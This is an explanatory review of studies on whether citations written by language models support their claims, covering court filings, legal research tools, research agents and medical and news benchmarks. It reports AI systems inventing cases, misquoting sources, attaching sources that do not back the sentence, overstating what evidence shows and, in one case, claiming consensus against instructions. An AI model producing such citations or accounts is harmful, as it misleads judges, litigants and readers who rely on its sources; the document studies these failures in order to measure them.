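# Do AI-Generated Citations Support Their Claims? Evidence from Legal and Regulatory Documents

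## What a citation asserts and how its accuracy is scored

A citation names the source behind a statement. Lawyers cite statutes and earlier court decisions, and government agencies cite the laws that empower them and the studies they rely on. Since about 2023, many of these writers have drafted with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next, and they produce citations as fluently as anything else. Such a citation may be sound, but it may also name a case that no court decided, or a real case on another subject. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and found that the number was growing from year to year.

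A writer who cites a source for a statement asserts both the statement and a provenance claim, which is that the source exists and supports the statement. Either can be true when the other is false. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of legal research software, gives the example of a writer who states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the decision on police warnings. The statement was good law when the paper was written, but the provenance claim was false.

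### What a reader may infer

Under *The Bluebook*, the standard US manual of legal citation, writers put a short "signal" before a citation to show how directly the source supports the sentence. Omitting the signal indicates the strongest support. According to Tarlton Law Library's *Bluebook Legal Citation*, it means that the cited authority directly states the proposition, is the source of a quotation, or is the source the text refers to.

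Miller (2026), in *Bluebook Signals Explained*, uses *Estelle v. Gamble*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision on medical care in prisons, to show how citation signals mark different degrees of support. A lawyer may cite *Estelle* with no signal for the proposition that prison officers must not be deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs, because the Court held exactly that. To cite it for the proposition that proper medical care for prisoners is important, the lawyer must write "see", because the Court did not say so directly and the reader must make a small inference. "Cf." marks an analogy, such as citing a ruling about a broken arm to support a sentence about a broken leg. Every form except "see generally", which points to background reading, needs a pincite, the exact page or paragraph where the cited material appears. A judge who sees a citation with no signal in a machine-written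 draft is entitled to assume that the source directly supports the sentence.

The eCFR's *Citations of Authority*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires every section of a rule to be published in the Code to have, or be covered by, a complete citation of its legal authority. The issuing agency is responsible for the "accuracy and integrity" of those citations and must amend them when the authority changes. A neighboring provision requires references to the Code to name the specific titles, parts, sections and paragraphs, and bars words like "herein" and "above" as too vague.

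Agencies also have to give reasons for their decisions. The leading case on that duty is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983, full text on Justia), which arose after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rescinded a requirement in 1981 that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained itself and that judges may not supply a reason the agency did not give. The Court also refused to accept reasons that the agency's side came up with on appeal. By that logic, an agency whose rule rests on a nonexistent study cannot count on its lawyers to find a better study later. The citation to that study is decisive, meaning that if it fails, a conclusion, rule or requirement loses its stated basis. Most citations in a long document are not decisive, and a reader cannot always tell from the page which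 ones are.

A government report that makes no rule may never come before a judge. Its readers, such as legislators or school officials, often rely on the citation instead of reading the study. They infer that the study exists and that it found what the report says it found.

### Two citations taken apart

Suppose a brief contains this sentence and citation:

> An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, 463 U.S. 29, 43 (1983).

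The case name identifies the parties, a trade association and an insurance company. "463 U.S. 29" means that the case begins on page 29 of volume 463 of the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions. The pincite, 43, is the page where the quoted words must appear exactly as the brief gives them, and 1983 is the year of decision. The case must also support the proposition, which is the sentence as a whole.

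All of it matches the text on Justia. However, the Court was itself quoting *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962) when it wrote those words in 1983, and a careful lawyer would note that.

The name and the address each identify the case independently, so a mismatch between them reveals an error. The pincite saves the reader from searching some thirty pages of opinion and dissent. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report a 2024 decision in which a federal court in Ohio warned that it would disregard case citations without pinpoint pages.

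Scientific references tend to make it easy to check that a source exists but laborious to check that it supports a claim. For example, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) write in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* that a system named LongCite improves citation by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. Their reference gives Jiajie Zhang and ten co-authors, the full title, the volume (*Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: ACL 2025*), pages 5098–5122, and a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article. A reader can use these details to establish quickly whether the article exists. But the page range covers the entire article, so a reader who doubts the statement about fine-tuning has to search those 25 pages for the relevant passage.

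### How a citation can fail

The failures below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to notice. Unless another source is named, the examples come from the court filings that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson collected. Their benchmark for citation-checking software uses the first five types.

1. There is no such source. A self-represented litigant in Nevada, someone conducting a case without a lawyer, cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". No such case exists.

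2. The name and the number belong to different sources. A lawyer in a Pennsylvania federal case cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the database number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision from New York. Anyone who tests only whether the number leads somewhere will miss this.

3. The pincite is wrong. The dissent in *State Farm*, as Justia prints it, places the majority's "rational connection" phrase on page 42. It stands on page 43. The slip is harmless and decades older than any chatbot, but a reader who opens page 42 and finds nothing there cannot tell at once whether the writer miscounted or made the phrase up.

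4. The quotation is altered or invented. A plaintiff suing a video-game company in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision, on the courts' "inherent power to police themselves". The quoted sentence does not appear in it.

5. The source is real and does not support the claim. A defense lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a Pennsylvania decision of 2007, for what a plaintiff must show about the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The opinion contains nothing on the point, and the only way to find that out is to read it.

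6. The law has since changed. Magesh and colleagues got an answer from Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, that applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That decision is real and no court has overturned it. It describes the standard from an earlier case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool even displayed a favorable mark beside *Reynolds* from Shepard's, the service that tracks how later courts have treated a case. A reader could open the link, find the standard there, and come away with dead law.

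Types 1 and 2 are fabricated citations. Type 5 is an unsupported citation, which Magesh and colleagues call "misgrounded." They argue that errors of the later types may be more dangerous than fabrication because they are subtler. To catch these errors, a reader must open the source, understand it, weigh its authority and compare it with the sentence. LexisNexis, which sells Lexis+ AI, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. This was arguably true by the narrowest definition, since the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be hallucination-free by that definition.

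Even type 1 is less clear-cut than it looks, because a citation missing from an index may be invented, repealed or not yet indexed. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) looked up statute citations from four language models in an index built from Ukrainian court decisions. The first version of the index lacked 54 of them, all of which were real provisions. A much larger version lacked four. Two gave article numbers higher than any in the code they cited, and one was real. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, though it looked like a repealed provision.

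The same paper contains an example of type 5. Ovcharov cites Magesh and colleagues as finding "fabricated citations" in 17–33% of responses. Magesh and colleagues counted responses that contained false information or relied on a source that did not support them, which includes invented cases but also other errors.

### Three ways a model comes to attach a citation

In the closed-book condition, a model cites from memory. It has no documents to consult, so it predicts the case name, volume and page word by word, as it does the rest of the sentence. The model usually reproduces the correct citation for a landmark case because the training text repeats it many times. The training text may contain almost nothing about an obscure case, and the output then has the right form but the wrong content. Citing from memory can lead to nonexistent cases, mismatched names and numbers, wrong pages, paraphrases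 in quotation marks, and outdated law, since the model's training data ends at some date.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents and then writes from them. Software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds stored documents with similar numbers, and adds the best matches to the model's instructions. The model then writes its answer and marks which document goes with which sentence. Fabricated citations become much rarer because the documents come from a real collection, but unsupported citations remain because similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther. A search based on similar wording can also return repealed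 law instead of current law, or a rule from the wrong state.

The third way is to write first and search afterwards. The model drafts its text without sources, and a second step looks for a passage to cite for each sentence. The typical failure is a passage on the right subject that does not establish the point. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, compared this method with giving the model sources first. When they gave ChatGPT five Wikipedia passages and told it to cite them, its citations scored about 73 out of 100 on both of the measures defined below. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the citations scored 26.7, though the answers were nearly as accurate (38.3, against 40.4 with the passages, on the test's scale).

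Saxena and colleagues found the reverse. They had people judge answers, nearly all of which were produced using the same small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Every claim was adequately supported in 78% of the answers that had citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those written with citations. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that their after-the-fact group included a method that verifies citations as it attaches them, while Gao and colleagues' software always attached the closest passage, whether or not it supported the sentence. If so, checking the passage against the sentence matters more than the order of writing and searching. Both experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but the kinds of failure follow from the methods' designs.

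"Afterwards" has a second meaning in this literature. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace a finished sentence back to its source through signals inside the model, such as attention patterns. This is closer to investigating where the sentence came from than to searching for a source that fits it, and the two-stage processing makes these methods computationally intensive.

### Support, recall and precision

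To score citations, someone first has to decide what counts as support. The usual starting point is a test by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, which they named Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Take a statement *s*, a time *t* at which someone reads it, and a set of passages *P*. Then

$$
\mathrm{AIS}(s,t,P)=
\begin{cases}
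1 & \text{if a generic reader would affirm "According to } P,\ s\text{"}\\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

with *s* understood as of time *t*. Their example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives his birth date, February 1943, and the release date, November 1968. Nowhere does it give his age. The statement passes, because a reader can do the subtraction. "He was 25" on its own does not qualify for the test until someone spells out who and when.

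The test does not check whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to separate measures. This is a serious gap for legal documents. The abortion answer above could pass because the standard does appear in the linked decision.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, built two rates on this test. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that their citations fully support:

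$$
\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{statements that need support}}
$$

They count every statement about the outside world as needing support, even "The Pope is Catholic", on the ground that what is obvious to one reader is not obvious to another. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

$$
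\text{citation precision}=\frac{T_{fs}+T_{ps}}{N}
$$

Here *N* is the number of citations, and *T<sub>fs</sub>* is the number that fully support their statement. *T<sub>ps</sub>* is the number that each support only part of a statement but together support all of it. For example, if one source shows that cycling helps the heart and another shows that it lowers cholesterol, a sentence claiming both benefits may cite both sources, and both count toward *T<sub>ps</sub>*.

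Here is a short answer with five statements and six citations, lettered A to F.

| Statement | Citations | What the reader finds | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A backs all of it | yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | B, C | each backs half, together all | yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | D | D backs all of it | yes | 1 of 1 |
| 4 | E, F | E backs half, F nothing | no | 0 of 2 |
| 5 | none | nothing to check | no | none |
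| Total | 6 | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 6 |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Researchers sometimes combine the two into F₁, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 63% here. Either number alone can make a system look better than it is. Deleting E and F raises precision to 100% and leaves recall unchanged, although the text is no better supported than before. A system can also add many citations in the hope that some will support the text, which raises recall but lowers precision.

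Human judges are slow, so Gao and colleagues computed both rates with a model trained to decide whether one text entails another. Scoring whole sentences causes a separate problem, which *ALiiCE* (2024) illustrates with a sentence that makes two claims. One source supports both claims, and a second source supports only one. The automatic score marks the second citation as redundant, though a careful writer might well have included it.

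The names of these measures are also not fully standardized. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) separates measures of whether text can be traced to evidence from measures of whether citations are correct and complete. The second kind often compares the citations with a list of expected citations. Saxena and colleagues use "citation recall" in this second sense, to mean the share of expected citations that appear. Ovcharov uses "citation precision" to mean only that the cited provision exists. Two papers that both report 90% precision may therefore have measured different things.

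### From claims to documents

Precision and recall are rates per citation and per statement. The person who signs a brief or issues a rule answers for the whole document, and on that scale the numbers look much worse. Suppose each claim has probability *p* of being supported, and errors strike independently of one another. A document with *n* claims is then wholly correct with probability *pⁿ*. For 40 claims at 95% each,

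$$
0.95^{40}\approx 0.13
$$

A model that gets 95% of claims right produces a 40-claim document with no errors about 13% of the time. At 99% accuracy per claim, that rises to 67%. For a 95% chance of an error-free document, accuracy per claim would have to be about 99.87%, or one wrong claim in 780.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. A single outdated case can introduce errors into every paragraph that relies on it, while a document on a well-covered subject may have none. The average is two bad claims per document either way, but the share of error-free documents depends on how the errors are distributed. If every claim failed in one document out of twenty and none failed in the rest, 95% of documents would be error-free. If every document had exactly two bad claims, none would be. Real errors probably cluster to some degree, which would put the true share somewhat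 above 13%.

Magesh and colleagues label whole answers, as did the human judges in Saxena and colleagues' comparison, who credited an answer only if every claim in it had support. Liu, Zhang and Liang score individual statements and citations. A tool that fails on 20% of claims is far worse than one that fails on 20% of answers.

### Support and source use

A citation can pass all of these tests even if the model never relied on the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes a medical system that answers a question about drug interactions from its training, then attaches a document that happens to confirm the answer. The document supports the claim, but source use is missing because the claim did not come from the document. Readers cannot tell this from the finished text, since the model could have written the same words if it had used the document. In the one small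 model whose internals van Dort and Heuss examined, the choice to cite seemed to depend heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document.

Administrative law has a related problem. In *State Farm*, the Court rejected reasons that lawyers supplied on appeal, however good they might be, because the agency had not acted on them. For someone checking a finished brief, whether a source supports the claim matters more than whether the model used that source to produce it. But whether the model used its sources affects how far to trust its next citation. If the documents did not shape its answers, good scores on questions where its memory and the documents agree are weak evidence of how it will do where they conflict, such as on questions where the law has recently changed.

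## Controlled tests of general systems that search and cite

Researchers test citations by asking a system questions and comparing each statement in its answers with the sources it cites. They first tested search engines that answer in a few paragraphs. More recent tests focus on research agents, which run many searches on their own and then write a long report with links.

In an early audit, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), who defined the recall and precision rates above, had human judges examine answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Gao and colleagues released the ALCE benchmark the same year. The ChatGPT scores of about 73 mentioned earlier come from its factual questions, and results were worse on its open-ended ones. According to Szeider's *Unmediated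 AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), even the best systems tested on ALCE fully supported only about half of their answers. Both tests used models that are now several generations old.

### Medical questions and SourceCheckup

SourceCheckup, published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, automatically tests whether the sources AI models cite support their medical answers. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI described an earlier version, in which a program generated questions like those people post on medical forums, and the model under test answered each one and listed its sources. The program then split each answer into individual statements and checked whether the listed sources supported each one. This version covered five models and 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. A language model made the comparisons, and its judgments matched the consensus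 of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

The published version covered seven models. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), the study's main results were that 50–90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and that about 30% of individual statements were unsupported even for GPT-4o with web search.

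These figures are compatible because a single unsupported statement makes a whole response fail, as with the 40-claim document above. If ten responses contain 100 statements and 30 are unsupported, anywhere from a few responses to all ten may fail, depending on how the errors cluster. The 50–90% range also covers seven models, while the 30% figure is for one model that could search the web.

*When Fluency Outpaces Provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, notes that even for models that retrieved documents, valid links did not ensure that the cited sources fully supported the claims.

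 GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since.

### Dead and invented links

The simplest check of a research agent's report is whether its links open. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried every link that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to 100 research questions. They looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed the address as invented if the archive had no copy.

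Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links failed and 3–13% looked invented. The second range is an estimate because some real pages are never archived. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent gave 113 links per question and had the highest share that looked invented, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question, of which 3.5% looked invented. Most of its dead links had once led to real pages.

Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, and from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

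A model can also find a real source and get its details wrong. Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague references, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for complete ones. With web search alone, it got every detail right for 28.2% of the references and put wrong details into 6.7%. In one case it changed the author's name from Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad". When software instead copied the entries from a computer science bibliography, 82.7% were perfect and none had wrong details. Most of the remaining errors came from references too vague to identify one paper.

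### Whether the linked pages support the claims

In August 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search engines and research agents on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. GPT-5 split the answers into statements and made about 80,000 judgments of whether a source supported a statement. On a sample of 100, its judgments correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human judges.

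Citation precision was 79.1% for GPT-5's research agent, 72.3% for You.com's, 62.1% for Microsoft Copilot's and 58.0% for Perplexity's. For Gemini's agent, the paper gives 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. GPT-5 with ordinary web search had a precision of 31.4%, so results for the same model varied widely with the product built around it.

Precision leaves out statements without citations, so Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also counted the relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported. These made up 12.5% of the total for GPT-5's agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with its precision of 58%, since every accurate citation implies a supported statement. Perhaps most of its accurate citations were for sentences that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

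In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 14 models in the first half of 2026. They drew on 130 research questions, but the reported success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered about 30. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the statement. A language model judged subject and factual support.

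| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links in these reports nearly always lead to a page on the right subject, but the page often doesn't support the sentence that cites it. However, the scoring was strict. A citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. A statement also failed if the judge was uncertain.

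Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. With 2 uses, the cited pages supported about 80% of the statements from each model. With 150 uses, the share fell to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4. The links worked and led to relevant pages throughout. The researchers attribute the drop to models confusing their sources when they have too many. More searching may also have led to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

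### Where the errors enter

Many research agents consist of several models that pass work to one another. One searches, another takes notes, and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source agents on 20 questions and compared what each model wrote with the material it had received.

Models that summarized one document at a time made errors in 1–15% of their sentences. In AI-Q, an agent from Nvidia, the model that summarized several search results together made errors in 62% of its sentences. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the citation was missing, incomplete or absent from the start. Both kinds of error would appear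 to a reader of the final report as an unsupported citation or a statement with no citation, but a good source may well exist for the second kind.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried two remedies: telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material, and giving it passages from the original pages instead of another model's notes. Citation recall rose by about 5 points. Their automatic judge's labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sampled sentences, so the breakdown of errors is approximate.

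### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A report can cite each source accurately and still overstate what the sources show together. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested for this in reports from seven systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They extracted about seven main conclusions from each report. One program then searched all the report's sources for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model compared the two sets of evidence and scored the conclusion's overstatement from 1 (none) to 5.

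One report concluded that a new method of generating images looked more promising than its main rival. A checker looking only for support would have accepted this conclusion, because a paper the report cited found that people preferred the new method's images. But a table in the same paper showed the new method scoring lower on a standard benchmark.

A score of 3 or more counted as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 25–27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored that high, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini's research agent. At most 3% of Sol's conclusions were severe overstatements (a score of 4 or 5), compared with 22–35% of Gemini's. GPT-5.6 Luna, which did about as well as Sol, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

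Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found overstatement in even newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. He took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers, hid those papers, and asked six systems whether anyone had studied the questions before. The systems said 43 times that an earlier paper had answered a question or come very close. In 34 of those cases, a separate check found that the paper differed from the question in several important ways. When the systems checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of their 34 mistaken claims, so they could evidently read the papers correctly but did not while writing the answer. The error rate of 34 in 43 does not apply generally, because Zyskind chose questions that no earlier paper had answered.

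### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran the largest test on news in 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31%. In an earlier BBC study, 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article.

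The judges were professionals, which is unusual in this field. The percentages count whole answers, so they are more comparable to SourceCheckup's 50–90% than to its 30%. All four companies have since changed the models behind these assistants.

### A literature review with a known answer

Most of these tests cannot show what a system failed to find, because nobody knows every relevant source. Al Kalbani and colleagues avoided this problem by using a published review of 102 articles on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The review's lead author helped to run the test. In July and August 2026, the team tested six tools, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two Gemini models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

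Five of the tools searched for the 102 articles. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. Much of the difficulty was in getting access, because some journals require a subscription, some sites block automated visitors, and some older articles exist online only as scanned images. After a researcher logged in to the university library, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

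The researchers then gave three tools all 102 articles and asked for a table with a supporting quotation and page number for each. A script searched the original articles for every quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and hyphenation.

| Tool | Quotations given | Word for word | On the stated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code | 101 | 101 | 98 |
| NotebookLM | 101 | 94 | 42 |

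Two of the tools thus made almost no copying errors, but judging what an article was about was harder. All three tools recognized the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth. But of the 84 articles that only mention it in passing, Codex classed 79% as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%.

Finally, each tool wrote a synthesis of the literature, which two experts scored without knowing which tool had written it. The experts found the syntheses largely accurate. NotebookLM used two direct quotations, and both citations were wrong. One gave the wrong page, and the other credited a published article with a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript. NotebookLM's synthesis also included a claim of "absolute consensus" on one point, although the instructions forbade claiming consensus that the sources did not demonstrate.

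One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as do several of the articles, but the plume was originally defined as warm and dry. The citation would pass any check of whether the source supports the claim, and only someone who knew the subject would notice the mistake. The study covers a single topic, and each tool did each task once, so the differences between tools may partly reflect chance.

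### Why the figures differ

ALCE scored the same models on different question sets and showed that harder questions produce worse citations. The subject also matters. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed on mathematics questions, compared with 17.4% on health care questions.

The definition of support can matter even more. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and to quote the words that backed each claim. Claude Opus 5's quotations gave at least partial support to 97.7% of its claims but full support to only 37.1%. In one answer, it said that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but the quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose, not the week. Such details were often elsewhere in the sections the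 model had read. When the researchers searched those sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%.

Excluding sources that can't be opened, rather than counting them as failures, can change a score by several points. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded the roughly 15% of sources that their software could not open. If the same share of citations pointed to such sources and each counted as a failure, the score for GPT-5's agent would drop from 79.1% to about 67%.

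Results for specialized systems also depend on whether one counts claims or whole reports. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on startups for venture capital investors. Two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 of its reports and found 84.2% fully supported, one of the best results in this literature, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. If errors were independent, only about 13% of reports would be fully supported, at 12 claims per report. The share that needed no correction was higher, at 30%, partly because the reviewers left some partly supported claims uncorrected, and perhaps also because errors clustered in some reports.

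| Test | What it counts | Judge | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SourceCheckup, seven models | whole answers | language model | 10–50% |
| SourceCheckup, GPT-4o with search | statements | language model | about 70% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | citations to pages that open | language model | 31–79% |
| Onweller and colleagues | statements paired with a cited page | language model | 24–77% |
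| Singha Roy and colleagues | main conclusions, against all cited sources | language model | 7–77% |
| Zhang and colleagues | claims, against the quotations given for them | language model | 13–78% |
| *DealsFlow* | cited claims | two people | 84% |

This table can't show a trend over time. GPT-5.4 scored 48% in one test and the older GPT-5 scored 79% in another, but the two tests used different questions, judges and rules.

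### From test questions to briefs and regulations

The pattern of errors probably applies to legal and regulatory documents better than the percentages do. Across these tests, most of the sources existed and were on the right subject, and the errors were in what the model said about them. A law clerk or agency reviewer who only confirms that each source exists would miss most of these errors.

Singha Roy and colleagues come closest to measuring decisive citations, because they examined main conclusions instead of every sentence. The best systems in their test materially overstated roughly a quarter of their conclusions. An agency makes the same kind of mistake if it writes "the evidence shows that this device prevents injuries" when its studies found a benefit only under certain conditions.

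These tests score what the model wrote before anyone corrected it, so their percentages are not error rates for filed briefs, which also depend on how carefully a lawyer checks the draft. The tools also worked mainly from the open web, but much legal material requires a subscription. The library experiment suggests that a tool without access will miss a large part of that material.

The tests also rarely assess whether the source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. For a legal brief, checking reliability includes checking whether the cited decision binds the judge and whether it is still good law, which the abortion standard in the Lexis+ AI answer was not.

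## Controlled tests of citations to law

Most of the tests above used questions about medicine, science or the news. Legal citations are well suited to this kind of testing because published decisions have names and numbers, so anyone with the right database can quickly check whether a cited case exists. Researchers have tested general chatbots, which often have no access to a legal database, and the research products that legal publishers sell to lawyers.

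### Models citing from memory

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked general-purpose models about US court decisions. Williams (2026) reports in *From Process to Evidence* that 58–82% of the answers were wrong. One task supplied a case's citation and year and asked what the court had decided. Dahl and colleagues scored this task by comparing two answers from the same model and counting a hallucination if the answers disagreed. This method misses any mistake that a model makes twice. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson later checked 300 of these answers by hand in Westlaw. The consistency test had passed 115 of them, but only 42 were correct.

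Those models are long out of date. The best evidence on how the problem has changed comes from an experiment that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson published in June 2026. They took court filings known to contain false citations and worked out prompts that could have produced them. They gave all 92 prompts to each of eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each version was once the default for free users, so self-represented litigants were likely to use it.

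One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay the court's filing fees. It describes her finances, including a joint bank account that covers only the essential expenses of a family of five, and tells the model to cite relevant cases but doesn't supply any.

The eight models produced more than 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit. They counted only fabricated citations, including any that paired a real case's number with a different name.

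Around 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. By mid-2024, the rate had fallen to 1.23% for the best release of GPT-4o. GPT-5.1, which is more than a year newer, had a rate of 6.57%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001).

The difference matters more for whole documents. If each model wrote one document per prompt, documents averaged about 11 citations. If errors are independent, a document with 11 citations has a 13% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which widens the gap further.

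All these rates are lower bounds because they leave out unsupported citations and the other subtler errors. The tests of general systems suggest that such errors are far more common than invented sources.

The citations also became harder to check. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and half of the cases it named had been cited more than 500 times. For one GPT-4o release, the median was 105. A less famous case may fit the client's facts better, but a reader is less likely to know it and may not find it for free. Liu and colleagues also collected human-written appellate briefs to test citation-checking software, and about 10% of the citations in them could not be found in CourtListener, a free database. Most of the missing ones had Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A litigant without a subscription can't easily tell whether such a case is missing from the free database or does not exist.

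The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases, so obscurity alone does not explain GPT-5.1's higher error rate. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 several times, so the 6.57% figure is out of date, but the experiment shows that a newer default model can invent more citations than an older one.

### A test of exact recall

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models without search and got much lower scores. They took 1,000 recent US court opinions and had language models turn them into short questions written as if by a practicing lawyer. In one question, a lawyer in New Jersey represents a passenger charged after police searched a car without a warrant, and wants to know which cases to cite. The answer key was the cases the court had cited in the original opinion.

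| Task | What the model had to do | Range of scores (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | List the cases the opinion cited | 0.1–6.8 |
| Completion | List the rest, given two to four of them | 0.8–6.4 |
| Error detection | Find and correct a wrong volume, page or series in a citation | 41–76 |
| Case matching | Name the case behind an anonymized set of facts | 35–74 |
| Case verification | Judge whether a named case is the right authority, and correct it if not | 67–96 |

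Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best on both retrieval and completion. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, was the best at detecting errors but scored only about 4 on each of the recall tasks.

The retrieval score is F₁, which gives no credit for a real and relevant case that the court did not cite, so a score of 6.8 does not mean that 93% of the citations were invented. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into real and invented cases, but they do not report how many were of each kind.

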